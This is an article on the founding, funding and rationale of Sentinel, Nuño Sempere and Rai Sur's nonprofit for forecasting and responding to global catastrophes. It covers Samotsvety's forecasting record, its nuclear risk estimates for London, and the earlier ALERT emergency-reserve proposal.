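# Sentinel: The Founding and Mission of Nuño Sempere's Global Catastrophe Foresight Team

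## Sempere's forecasting work before Sentinel

Sentinel is a small nonprofit that watches the news for early signs of global catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear wars. The forecaster Nuño Sempere proposed it around the end of 2023 and built it during 2024 with his cofounder, Rai Sur. They wanted a team of forecasters to give warning weeks or days ahead and a reserve of people ready to act on it.

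### Judgemental forecasting and the Brier score

Sempere works in judgemental forecasting. Forecasters assign probabilities to future events ("a 70% chance that the ceasefire lasts until June") and later check them against what happens. They rely on reading, rough arithmetic and judgement, usually without a formal statistical model. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments in the 2010s, found that some participants were reliably more accurate than the rest. Good Judgment, the company that came out of that research, awards such people the title of Superforecaster, though others use the word loosely.

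The usual yardstick is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. For N yes-or-no questions, the version that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* introduces, it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes" on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't. The squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.09, and the score is their average, 0.065. Someone who said 50% both times would score 0.25.

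Scores in this version run from 0 to 1. Some platforms instead add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question and raises the maximum to 2. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains that statisticians conventionally halve this sum, which brings the maximum back to 1. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the 0 to 2 scale, so a person who always answers 50% scores 0.5 there.

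### Estimation and evaluation at QURI

Before Sentinel, Sempere worked as a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that produces software and research on estimating uncertain quantities. QURI's programs include Squiggle, a small programming language that lets users enter a range such as "40 to 60" instead of a single number and carry the uncertainty through a calculation. In March 2021, Sempere and his colleague Ozzie Gooen launched another QURI program, Metaforecast, a search engine that lets users look up a topic and see current probabilities from different forecasting platforms for questions about it.

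Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, gave Sempere $10,000 for Metaforecast at the end of 2021. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reported that after three years the site was still online but had been costly to maintain, and that the dashboards its makers had added "didn't take off".

Sempere also spent much of this period evaluating other people's work. He posts as NunoSempere on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In June 2021 he reviewed how the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 and 2019 grantees had done, and published short evaluations of organisations concerned with humanity's long-run future. In March 2022 he tried to estimate the value of pieces of research by asking researchers to compare the pieces with one another.

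By May 2023 Sempere had left QURI for independent consulting. In a comment on his profile at Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, he wrote that one bottleneck at QURI had been too much emphasis on technical aspects and too little on the social side. He was explaining why he liked someone else's project to help communities reach better beliefs together. Without such work, he argued, the people with the best models may be unable to communicate them to others, which he called "a Cassandra situation". He also said he had a strong aversion to doing this work himself because he lacked the finesse and patience it takes.

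### Samotsvety

According to the EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting*, Misha Yagudin, Sempere and Eli Lifland were the main founders of Samotsvety, the forecasting group from which Sentinel later drew its first forecasters. The group made its reputation in CSET-Foretell, a forecasting contest that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology set up to inform US policy. The contest later moved to the University of Maryland and became INFER.

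Leaderboards there rank people by how far they beat the crowd. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an accuracy score that builds on the Brier score and compares each forecaster with everyone else, so a negative number means better than the crowd. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives these results for the team of Sempere, Yagudin and Lifland:

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team |
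|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 |
| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 |

A group the platform labelled "Pro Forecasters" scored −0.267 in 2021. The members placed fifth, sixth and seventh individually in the first season. They took four of the top five places in the next season, with Sempere in second place.

These margins are large, but they don't show how many times more accurate the team was. One Brier score can beat another by at most 2, so a figure of −3.259 must be a total over many questions, and a team that answers more questions has more chances to add to it. The platform's scoring rule was also not "proper", meaning that in some situations forecasters could expect a better score by entering a higher probability than the one they believed. Scores on Good Judgment Open are easier to interpret because they are averages. As of May 2023, Sempere's was 0.206, against a median of 0.29. Several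 of his colleagues had done better relative to the median, including Jonathan Mann, with 0.156 against 0.246.

The best-known praise for Samotsvety came from Alexander. In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), he called the group "some of the best superforecasters in the world" and said it had won CSET-Foretell "by an absolutely obscene margin". Alexander had funded Sempere a few months earlier, and the line he quoted about Samotsvety being "around twice as good" as the next team came from Sempere's own newsletter. Sempere has been more restrained since. When a supporter of Sentinel later wrote that Samotsvety was far and away the best forecasting team in the world, he replied that this "seems overstated". He said that the Swift Centre, Good Judgment and the professional forecasters at Metaculus, a large forecasting site, were also pretty good, and that his own side's advantage over them was focus.

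### The invasion of Ukraine

On Sentinel's website, Sempere traces the project partly to two experiences in 2022, alongside growing doubts about long-range AI forecasts. The first was Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February. He and Yagudin predicted it about two weeks beforehand and made about $19,000 betting on it in prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

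The market was on Insight Prediction, which had only just opened to the public. *Interlude*, a newsletter post from that February, told readers to use their own discretion about joining. Insight Prediction's founder, Douglas Campbell, whom Alexander quotes in *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), said that the invasion market had done nearly $400,000 in trades and still stood at only 78% on the eve of the war. Campbell blamed this partly on a single large trader, who had bought most of the "No" shares and by the end perhaps all of them. A "Yes" share bought for 78 cents at that point paid out a dollar within days. Campbell thought that anyone who came away with $20,000 had missed a chance to make $200,000 quickly. Sempere had a reason to hold back, though. In the February 2022 issue of his *Forecasting Newsletter*, he warned that the platform could still turn out to be a scam. Campbell replied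 indignantly that Sempere had received his winnings.

One correct bet is weak evidence of skill. Nobody can score the forecast, because Sempere doesn't give the probability he and Yagudin assigned to war at the time. Others also saw the danger. According to Campbell, experts were calling war imminent, and Metaculus had been well above Insight's price. The episode mattered to Sempere because he and Yagudin had been right two weeks ahead but had achieved little beyond their winnings. He writes that they were disappointed that they hadn't been able to help enough people get out of Ukraine or Russia, to prepare, or to affect the outcome.

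### The nuclear risk estimates

Two weeks into the war in Ukraine, some people in the effective altruism movement were wondering whether to leave big cities. Between 6 and 10 March, five members of Samotsvety and three other forecasters estimated the risk of dying from a nuclear explosion in London within the next month (Samotsvety, 2022). Their combined estimate was 24 micromorts, or a 24-in-a-million chance of death. For a person with fifty years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours. The group did not recommend leaving, because the hassle and lost work would outweigh that loss.

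The forecasters broke the question into four steps and multiplied the probabilities. To combine their estimates, they dropped the highest and lowest, converted each remaining probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds (multiply n of them together and take the nth root), and converted the result back into a probability. When forecasters differ by a factor of a hundred or more, an ordinary average depends mostly on the largest estimate. A single estimate near zero can sharply lower a geometric mean, so the group trimmed the extremes. Including them lowers the March figure from 24 micromorts to 3.1.

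The most detailed criticism came from J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy scholar at the think tank New America who had worked in the US Senate on the approval of New START, the arms control treaty with Russia. He went through the forecast step by step and estimated a risk about fifteen times as high.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
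| London is hit, if they do | 18% | 65% |
| An informed person fails to get out beforehand | 25% | 70% |
| Share of people killed if a bomb reaches central London | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of death within the month | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Scoblic argued that there is no record of nuclear war to start from, because nobody has ever used a nuclear weapon against a country that also had them. The forecasters had set their starting point low partly because of "new de-escalation methods" since the Cold War, but they linked to a page about the Washington–Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963. Meanwhile, several arms control treaties had collapsed. He objected most to the 18%, which implies an 82% chance that a nuclear war already under way in Europe would stop short of London. Whether anyone can control escalation at that point is among the oldest unsettled questions in nuclear strategy. He also wrote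 that expressing nuclear war in lost hours "trivializes the apocalypse" and would put policymakers off.

Yagudin and Sempere answered that their readers were unusually alert people who would leave early, which accounts for a factor of nearly three. They added that Scoblic had adjusted upwards from an earlier estimate of 0.38% a year for a US–Russian exchange. That estimate was an ordinary average of several forecasts, and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.13%. Scoblic accepted that this second point would lower his number slightly, and that people who really followed an early plan to leave would have better odds. The two sides did not agree on escalation. The forecasters said that a hard question need not have an answer near 50%. With four possible outcomes, from a one-off accident to a strike on London, total ignorance would give each of them 25%. Scoblic replied that one can make the risk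 to London arbitrarily small by splitting "the war stays contained" into more and more separate outcomes. He was right, which leaves the 18% and the 65%, the largest gap in the table, as two judgements about an event without precedent.

By October, Russia was losing ground and had declared several Ukrainian regions its own. Samotsvety (2022) repeated the exercise with seven forecasters, who put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine at 5.3% within a month and 16% within a year. They put the chance of London being hit within a month at about 0.02%, up from 0.012% in March. They calculated this by multiplying the 5.3% by a 2.5% chance that the conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine and a 14% chance that London would be hit if it did. This time the group advised readers to leave major cities if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon.

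The October post also shows that the forecasters behind these figures disagreed widely. Their seven estimates of the chance of nuclear use in Ukraine within a month were 27%, 9%, 8%, 7%, 4%, 2% and 0.1%. The ordinary average is 8.2%, and the geometric mean of the odds, excluding the highest and lowest answers, is 5.3%. Estimates of the chance that London would be hit within a month once a nuclear war had reached NATO ranged from 0.2% to 99.85%. The forecasters' direct estimate of the risk to London in October was 0.066%, three times the product of the steps, although the direct question covered a shorter period and should have had the lower answer. The group corrected an error in its aggregation the day after publishing, and two weeks later added a note that the estimates already seemed out of date.

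Because his probability had moved so much in the update, Sempere thought he had probably failed to allow for what might happen next in his earlier forecast, and that the group should perhaps keep its forecasts closer to 50%. Other members disagreed because the March forecast had covered only a month. Sempere also regretted not deferring more to a former senior US official who had told him there was a 20% chance of Russian nuclear use by the end of the year.

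Russia used no nuclear weapon in the following year, which gives the 16% forecast a Brier score of 0.0256 on the 0 to 1 scale. A forecast of 1% would have scored better, but a single outcome isn't enough to determine which forecaster had judged the danger correctly. Testing a probability such as 0.02% would take thousands of comparable forecasts. Samotsvety's contest record is a reason to take its members seriously on questions that resolve within months, but it is much weaker support for their probabilities of nuclear war.

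People still used the forecasts. Alexander, who had recently turned down a friend's offer of a refuge in the empty part of northern California, found the March forecast reassuring. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* lists coverage in WIRED and El País, and a CNN article that gave 0.8% as the group's probability of a Russian nuclear weapon hitting London before February 2023. That figure was actually the group's annualised probability of any exchange between Russia and NATO that killed at least one person; the equivalent for London was about 0.14% on the group's own numbers. In his history of Sentinel, Sempere recalls that readers said they found the estimates useful for making decisions, which he suggests "might be an early proof of concept".

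## From the ALERT proposal to a registered nonprofit

Sentinel's design goes back to the COVID-19 pandemic. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), put his usual work aside for a year and helped launch Epidemic Forecasting, an improvised research and policy group. Sempere also took part. The group collected data, published in leading journals and advised legislators and international bodies. *Emergency response team*, an early Sentinel recruiting page, cites the group as an example for reservists because it formed quickly as the pandemic began and later advised a few governments in poorer countries.

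### The ALERT proposal

Kulveit and Gavin Leech, who had also worked on the COVID response, thought the group could have done far more with preparation. It had run short of project managers who understood research, and it had worked only because its core members already knew one another. In April 2022 they proposed a standing arrangement for the next crisis, called ALERT (Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team), in *Case for emergency response teams*, which lists Leech under his username, technicalities. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now.

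To Leech and Kulveit, a full-time team seemed unworkable because the people they most wanted had more useful things to do than wait for a disaster. They proposed a reserve of 30 to 50 people with other work, each of whom could switch to an emergency at two days' notice with more than 90% probability. The obvious candidates were academics, consultants and the self-employed. PhD students were also appealing because they can change projects quickly with a supervisor's approval, often without extra funding. Reservists would form teams of five to ten around a field such as biology or machine learning, and the reserve as a whole would include lawyers, hardware engineers and people who run clinical trials.

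The reserve would belong to a "dormant" institution, perhaps a set of legal entities in the US, the EU and a third country. The institution would keep money in the bank, have managers on call and be able to hire people immediately. Every year the reservists would spend 7 to 14 days together on a war game or a small real problem.

When to activate ALERT was less settled. Leech and Kulveit wanted someone to monitor the world and call up a team when risk crossed a clearly specified and "relatively low" threshold, yet they also wrote that the bar for activation should be high. They expected much of the project's value to come from events that nobody currently foresees, which they conceded would be harder to identify. A threshold for such events seems hard to specify in advance. Their examples of suitable emergencies included COVID-19 and a massive geomagnetic storm. They excluded relief after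 local natural disasters because many organisations already specialise in it.

By June 2022 the project was looking for a director. Leech advertised the job in Buonanno and Lizka's *Who's hiring?* (2022), an EA Forum thread, saying that the role was fully funded and that a UK charity would handle the money. ALERT had no staff yet, only about 40 volunteers and a board of Kulveit, Leech, Vishal Maini and Ales Flidr. Leech expected that once ALERT was running, the director would spend about an hour on a quiet day listening to forecasters and deciding whether to call up the reservists. He doubted that binding contracts were the right way to get reservists to come. ALERT would probably pay them a stipend in quiet times and a wage in an emergency, but he was counting mostly on them wanting to work on whatever was then the most important thing in the world.

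In October Leech reported that ALERT had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and that it was well on the way to hiring a director after 30 interviews and trials. It still needed a board member who knew geopolitics.

ALERT closed without spending any money. Leech announced this in September 2023 and partly blamed the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. He also cited "an understandable lack of buy-in" for an organisation with extremely broad responsibilities, an unpredictable wait for results and a fairly large discretionary fund. He didn't explain how FTX's collapse had contributed to the closure. ALERT evidently still had some money, because he said that one of two planned successors, focused on biology, would use it.

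### Sempere's cheaper version

Sempere took up the idea within months. He posted his own proposal, *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, on Manifund in the last weeks of 2023. (It links to his blog post from 7 November, and one early donor mentioned other projects he wanted to fund before 31 December.) Sempere thought that people had theorised enough about ALERT and that the problem was execution. Several people had taken on the project and then given it up because of "the vicissitudes of life".

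He proposed to start small. He would find out which of the earlier volunteers could drop their work in an emergency, and ask the committed ones to clear it with their bosses. He would recruit forecasters, for instance from Samotsvety, and set up at least a crude way for them to activate the reserve. Then he would run an exercise on a problem the reservists hadn't expected. He would leave better alarms, pay for reservists and cover in every time zone for later.

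For this he wanted a few people to give $20,000 to $50,000 each, and he promised to contribute his own time and money from his consulting business. He also described an "ambitious ask", a budget large enough that lack of money would never limit the project, but called it a red herring. Earlier attempts had sought that kind of money and failed. Getting it required the trust of large funders, who in his experience moved slowly. He also preferred not to set up an institution, at least at first.

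Joel Becker, a friend of Sempere's, offered $5,000, and Isaak Freeman, whose Future Forum event had brought ALERT half of its key introductions, matched it. These donations make up the $10,000 that Sentinel later recorded as its first funding, half the minimum Sempere had hoped to get from a single backer. Sempere also names Leech as an early donor on Sentinel's history page. Leech called the earlier ALERT his most important project of the previous year and said he had personally verified a great deal of demand for something like it, from both institutions and volunteers. He said Sempere had the qualities of honesty, clarity and a huge appetite for information, "while lacking some others".

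Becker had given almost no thought to who should lead such a project. As he roughly remembered it, Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders in effective altruism, had hesitated over ALERT-style projects because it set a very high bar for their leader. He thought Open Philanthropy and its circle were too distrustful of outsiders, which made him more comfortable ignoring the question. He said there was a "decently high" chance that he was wrong to ignore it, and that if he thought it through he might decide Sempere was the wrong person. He cared more that ALERT needed someone to take responsibility for it and that Sempere was willing.

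He also worried that the team would raise an alarm and nobody would respond. His own project, Dendritic, was meant to combine monitoring, alarms and response in one organisation, though only for biological threats.

Sentinel's usual founding date of 2024 is consistent with the record, because the $10,000 arrived in March of that year and the forecasters, the first reservists and the name all came afterward.

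### A new name and a smaller reserve

Sempere at first kept the name ALERT. Quinn Dougherty objected on Manifund that the word "longtermist" was unnecessary and would draw people into philosophical tangents. Nathaniel Cooke, an early collaborator, also wanted it gone. For a while the project was plain "Alert", with the letters standing for nothing. Then Kulveit insisted on a different name altogether, and it became Sentinel. (It has no connection with the pandemic surveillance programme called Sentinel, a 2025 award recipient of the MacArthur Foundation (2025), or with the funder Sentinel Bio.)

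The new project inherited less from ALERT than Sempere had expected. Some former members helped, and one of the spin-offs committed some funding, but he never received the list of volunteers. The old project wrote to the volunteers itself and pointed them to a new sign-up form, and by Sempere's account "we lost a supermajority in the transition". As a result, Sentinel had to start almost from nothing on the easiest step in his proposal, gathering reservists whom others had already found. It recruited about five reservists with its first $10,000.

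Cooke left during the same period. He and Sempere had worked together on *A Gentle Introduction to Risk Frameworks Beyond Forecasting*, which Sempere edited and published, and still considered a good result after they parted. They disagreed about the shape of the project and how to run it. Cooke wanted to make decisions democratically, while Sempere preferred to delegate them quickly. This is Sempere's account, and he gives no example of a decision they disagreed on. A team that must act within days has an obvious reason to prefer delegation. But delegation also makes Becker's unanswered question about the leader more important, because much then depends on one person's judgement about whom to trust.

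### Rai Sur and the two teams

Rai Sur joined as cofounder in 2024, when the project was already running. According to *Sentinel* (rai and Sempere, 2025), a fundraising post that Sur signed with his first name, he had earlier cofounded Alongside, a cryptocurrency finance company now called Universal, and been its chief technology officer. The company raised more than $13 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sur oversaw systems that held $6 million in assets without a hack. He had also worked at Microsoft on software for training AI models across many machines.

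The cofounders divided the work along the lines of the original idea. *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024) lists Sempere as Head of Foresight and Sur as Head of Emergency Response.

Sempere found it easy to set up the foresight team. He recruited the forecasters, led them for a few weeks and then let them take turns. As of 13 August 2024 it had four members, all from Samotsvety:

- Sempere himself.
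- Lisa Murillo, a superforecaster who later concentrated on biological and geopolitical risks.
- Vidur Kapur, a superforecaster with degrees in medicine and public health who had worked as a biosecurity researcher.
- Tolga Bilge, a superforecaster and policy researcher at ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

The emergency response team came together more slowly. The August list has ten names, including Sempere, Sur and the biosecurity consultant Alex Demarsh, who was acting more as an adviser than as a reservist. The other seven were Leech, who had founded the consultancy Arb Research with Sempere's old teammate Misha Yagudin; Dusan Nesic, chief operating officer of the AI safety organisation PIBBSS; Vivian Belenky, who researched technical defences against biological threats; Raymond Douglas, who directed a residency programme; Nathan Young, a product manager who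 had worked on the Coronavirus Tech Handbook; Mathias Bonde, who had cofounded and directed the Center for Effective Aid Policy; and Sapphire, a former cryptocurrency entrepreneur and animal rights advocate.

Most of them had started or run something, which suited a plan that emphasized initiative. The team was thin compared with the 2022 design. Its seven members were less than a quarter of the smallest reserve that Leech and Kulveit had thought adequate, and the memo lists no specialist in nuclear weapons, meteorology or law. J. S. Denain, who donated to Sentinel later in 2024, went through both teams person by person on Manifund. Denain did not know several of the members and described the donation as largely a vote of confidence in Sempere.

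### Money and legal form

Sempere's attitude to money changed during 2024. In a progress report on Manifund that year, he wrote that he was barely paying himself. He leaned towards a small project that could last indefinitely over a larger one whose survival would depend on a big funder's decision. He had put off applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on grants, partly because he found the form "baroque". By July, however, that fund and a private donor had provided $85,000. Maini, who had sat on ALERT's board, was encouraging the cofounders to think bigger.

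The 2024 memo set out three annual budgets, all of which would have paid both cofounders a salary. The smallest would have paid for five forecasters and 20 reservists, and the largest for seven forecasters and 40 reservists, about the size ALERT had aimed for. Sempere and Sur put the largest budget at $851,500, but the items they listed, plus the 30% they added for taxes and overhead, add up to $864,500.

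Sentinel could not yet take charitable donations in its own name, so it used a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money on a project's behalf. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommended grant of $131,000 to Sentinel, with Epistea, a Czech association, as the receiving charity. The fund pays some applicants in advance and counts the advance towards the later recommendation. The $131,000 may include part of the July money, so adding the two sums could count some of it twice.

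With the July money the cofounders began incorporating in the US, and during 2025 Sentinel became a 501(c)(3), the US tax status for charities, with help from the support organisation Impact Ops. Scott Alexander's grants programme then gave it $50,000. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists 42 winners out of 654 applications. Sempere evaluates applications for the same programme, so an outside funder helped to cover his grant. Alexander had also been one of six advisers on the part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round that accounted for $130,000 of Sentinel's $131,000. His role in both makes the two grants less independent of each other than they look, although the fund did not publish how each adviser had rated Sentinel.

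| Date | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $10,000 | First donations, through Manifund |
| July 2024 | $85,000 | Private donor and Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Second half of 2024 | $345,800, $544,700 or $851,500 a year | Budgets proposed to funders |
| 2025 | $50,000 | ACX grant |
| November 2025 | About $700,000 | Money in hand towards a budget of about $1.6 million; 501(c)(3) status in place |

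The $700,000 must have come largely from other donors, whom rai and Sempere did not name. It would last a little over two years at Sentinel's spending rate at the time, $300,000 a year. Their account appears to be the latest full public one of Sentinel's finances. Earlier in 2025, its funding had been less secure. In *Forecasting global disasters*, his application for the ACX grant, Sempere (2025) wrote that without new funding the team would work until the end of the year while it approached other foundations. If they declined, it would try to support itself through subscriptions or services to hedge funds, and if that failed it would close or shrink drastically.

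Donors also influenced which half of the project grew. Many of those who explained their gifts on Manifund praised the weekly brief, known at the time as the minutes, in which the forecasters publish their warnings. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, wrote that it had become his main source of news on topics other than AI, but that he was "more cautious about the rapid response angle". Robert Cousineau, by contrast, gave mainly out of interest in the response team. By 2025, Sempere was telling funders that Sentinel had concentrated on foresight and automated tools, "essentially due to funder apetite". In November 2025, emergency response was the only part of the $1.6 million budget with no money, although Sentinel still described itself in its newsletter in March 2026 as both a foresight team and an emergency response team.

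## The argument for joining early warning to response

In 2024, Sentinel described its purpose as "foreseeing and reacting to globally catastrophic and existential events". Its newsletter page singled out catastrophes "of a speculative nature". The forecasters would watch for events that might escalate, such as a cyberattack, a North Korean missile test, or a joke by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that his company had already achieved human-level AI. If they were worried enough, they would alert the response team, then the public, and then help the responders work out what might happen next.

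By November 2025, rai and Sempere were calling Sentinel an open-source intelligence organisation, one that works from public material such as news, social media and satellite images. It would build software, publish forecasts and earn readers' trust in calm periods, and take "fast, permissionless action" in a crisis. Sempere and Sur had been more ambitious in 2024, when they hoped Sentinel would grow into an intelligence agency for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They wanted it to be independent of any state because they thought state agencies were too focused on national goals such as winning AI races.

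The case for this design rests on four claims: detailed pictures of future catastrophes are often wrong, good forecasters do well over weeks and months, large institutions are slow in a crisis, and small private groups can sometimes do better. The conclusion is that the people who give the warning and the people who act on it should work in one organisation.

### Doubts about long-range forecasts

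In January 2023, Sempere explained his unease with estimates that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80% or more. His own estimate was about 10%. He objected to long chains of argument built on concepts that predate modern AI systems and become imprecise when applied ten or thirty years ahead. One lesson he drew was to look more favourably on protections that work against many kinds of disaster, such as bunkers.

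That November, Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, extended his doubts to forecasters, including his own group. People who forecast next month's events can improve because they soon learn what they got wrong, but people who forecast the 2040s don't get that feedback. Short-range work may even teach bad habits, because "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for a month and possibly terrible advice for twenty years. Bayesian reasoning, in which people start with a set of hypotheses and shift their confidence between them as evidence comes in, works only if the set includes the true hypothesis. Sempere suspected that for AI it didn't. His example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the dangers of AI since the 2000s and still failed to predict the rise of large language models.

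Sempere gave this as a reason for starting Sentinel. In the *ALERT* proposal on Manifund, he wrote that an emergency reserve did not require him to trust anyone's concepts or to forecast AI precisely. The more surprising the future, the better the reserve would compare with the alternatives, so he called it "a bet on variance".

But surprise also makes the forecasters' job harder. They can only raise an alarm about something they recognise as a warning sign. Their list of hypotheses about the next month can omit the true one, just as a longer-range list can, although they find out sooner when the horizon is short.

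The evidence against long-range forecasting is mixed too. Sempere quotes Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, but he also cites a later study in which experts forecasting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, which he called not terrible. He thought it would be a mistake to abandon AI forecasting for scenario planning, which might be worse. Some protections also take years to build, and Leech and Kulveit allowed that sustained work long beforehand might be the best way to influence a critical moment. These points support adding a short-range team to the existing long-range work, which is roughly what rai and Sempere ask for when they say too little of the money goes to groups that react as events unfold.

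Sentinel's founders may not need black swans to make their argument, though they talk about them a lot. Black swans are rare events with very large effects that few people had thought of beforehand. In October 2024, with Sentinel's work in mind, Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that various calamities would kill more than a million people in a single year during the next decade. It gave 23% for war and 22% for a natural pandemic, both of which people have worried about for centuries. These are ten-year forecasts, the kind that Sempere trusts least, but if they are anywhere near right, a team that watched only for familiar disasters would have plenty to do.

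### Forecasting over weeks and months

Linch Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, had already made the case for short-range warning in *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (2022). He observed that most forecasting covers periods of a week to about three years, yet people usually justify it by appealing to the far future. Zhang thought short-range forecasts could still reduce existential risk by giving a few weeks' notice of a crisis. If COVID-19 had a fatality rate of 100%, he argued, two or three weeks' warning would lead most biosecurity specialists in effective altruism, and many other people, to stop their other work and respond to it.

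Zhang's proposed centre was much larger than Sentinel, with 50 to 1,000 staff organised somewhat like a hedge fund. "Cold teams" would revisit each question every 3 to 12 months. "Signal teams" would look for news that should change a probability, such as a cluster of pneumonia cases in one city, and "hot teams" would update the forecasts within a day. Once the probability of an existentially threatening pandemic crossed a preset threshold, the centre would alert trusted decision-makers. He suggested roughly defining such a pandemic as an incurable disease that kills everyone it infects, spreads from each patient to more than four others and has already infected over 1,000 people.

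Sentinel combines an open-source intelligence arm with a crisis response unit, two variants that Zhang considered promising. It publishes its forecasts, whereas Zhang wanted them private by default, partly because forecasters may come across dangerous information.

A commenter objected that Zhang had asserted that short-range forecasts would be useful without showing it. The commenter asked what people could do with the extra weeks that they couldn't do otherwise, and how much that would be worth. Zhang conceded that the post argued from a single extended hypothetical. He had also admitted that nobody yet knew what the clearest warning signs for AI would be. The commenter's question is still the right one to ask of Sentinel, because even an accurate, early forecast may change nothing.

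As with Samotsvety's nuclear estimates, an ordinary track record is weak evidence that someone can foresee catastrophes. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year and another says 0%. On average the catastrophe takes 50 years to happen, and until it does, the second forecaster has the better record. Even afterwards, their Brier scores barely differ. Over 49 years without the catastrophe and one with it, the first forecaster's squared errors add up to 49 × 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.98 and the second's add up to 1, a difference of 0.0004 per year.

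Short-range accuracy also varies by subject. Open Philanthropy cites a Metaculus analysis of 152 resolved questions about AI, in which the site's forecasts were better than chance but less accurate than its average across all subjects.

### VaccinateCA and the case for small groups

Sempere and Sur relied mainly on the example of VaccinateCA to argue that private citizens can outdo a slow government. Patrick McKenzie, an American technologist living in Japan, recounts it in *The story of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress, 2022). In mid-January 2021, California reported that it had administered 27% of the COVID-19 vaccine doses it had received, ranking 49th among the states. People were phoning dozens of pharmacies and clinics to find a dose. On 14 January, McKenzie suggested on Twitter that somebody build a website listing where the vaccine was available, and offered to pay for the servers.

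About 70 people helped on the first night. McKenzie called a pharmacy in San Francisco and asked whether a 65-year-old could get the vaccine, and the pharmacist told him. The volunteers made about 125 calls that Thursday, found 24 sites with doses and listed them online. By late May, VaccinateCA was tracking more than 75,000 locations across the United States and supplying the information to Google and other map publishers.

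Sempere and Sur say it saved thousands of lives. McKenzie wrote in 2022 that it had helped healthcare providers save "many thousands". He later said it "probably" saved a few thousand, in his introduction to the Complex Systems episode *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*. McKenzie's figures are an insider's estimates, but the volunteers clearly did something useful that nobody else was doing.

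The story reflects better on volunteers than on states, but governments had successes too. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, delivered the vaccines, and McKenzie calls it one of the most effective research projects in history. He also writes that Japan, which had vaccinated under 2% of its people when he returned home, covered more than half within three months. The volunteers soon worked with government as well. In *Key Mostly Outward-Facing Facts From the Story of VaccinateCA*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of McKenzie's account, officials are sceptical at first and give more help once the volunteers deliver. VaccinateCA later drew on data from pharmacy chains and county health departments. It closed earlier than planned in the summer of 2021, after funders decided that the supply problem was over and redirected grants they had promised.

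McKenzie was reacting to a failure that was already in the news, about a year into the pandemic, rather than to an early forecast. A forecast might have helped, since regulators had authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, almost five weeks before his tweet. But forecasters would have had to predict that nobody would keep a list of where the doses were, which is a much odder question than whether an outbreak will spread.

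The other two model cases are weaker. World Central Kitchen, a charity founded by the chef José Andrés, served nearly 4 million meals in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, according to marketing material that Sempere and Sur quote. It arrived after the storm struck, and it does the kind of disaster relief that Leech and Kulveit had ruled out for ALERT.

Winfried Stöcker, a German doctor, developed the Lübeck vaccine against COVID-19 in March 2020. He tried it on himself, then on family and employees, and organised a vaccination drive at his airport without waiting for controlled trials. Police stopped the drive, and a court fined him €250,000, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Euroimmun's founder Stöcker faces a fine of 250,000 euros*. The Lübeck regional court later overturned the conviction, though the acquittal was not yet final when Particle.news published *Lübeck Court Acquits Stöcker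 in Case Over Unauthorized 2021 COVID Vaccinations*. The judges based their decision on how doctors had received the syringes, so it doesn't settle whether the vaccine worked. Sempere and Sur thought the vaccine probably should have gone ahead, but acknowledged that Stöcker's defenders were easier to find than his critics. Stöcker acted early, but he was responding to a pandemic that had already begun.

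By July 2026, Sentinel had dropped the Lübeck vaccine from its list of inspirations. The list included the Famine Early Warning System Network, the only entry whose main job is warning.

### Warning and action under one roof

Zhang's best evidence for joining early warning to response is two cases in which people recognized a threat early but did too little about it. Many effective altruists took COVID-19 seriously early on, and some bought masks and food, but few did much to slow the disease. Some predicted the invasion of Ukraine and bet on it, yet nobody planned the evacuation of fellow effective altruists there until the war had started. There are also examples of people acting well without a forecast. But Sentinel's founders offer no example of a team that was already in place, acted on an early forecast, and averted a disaster.

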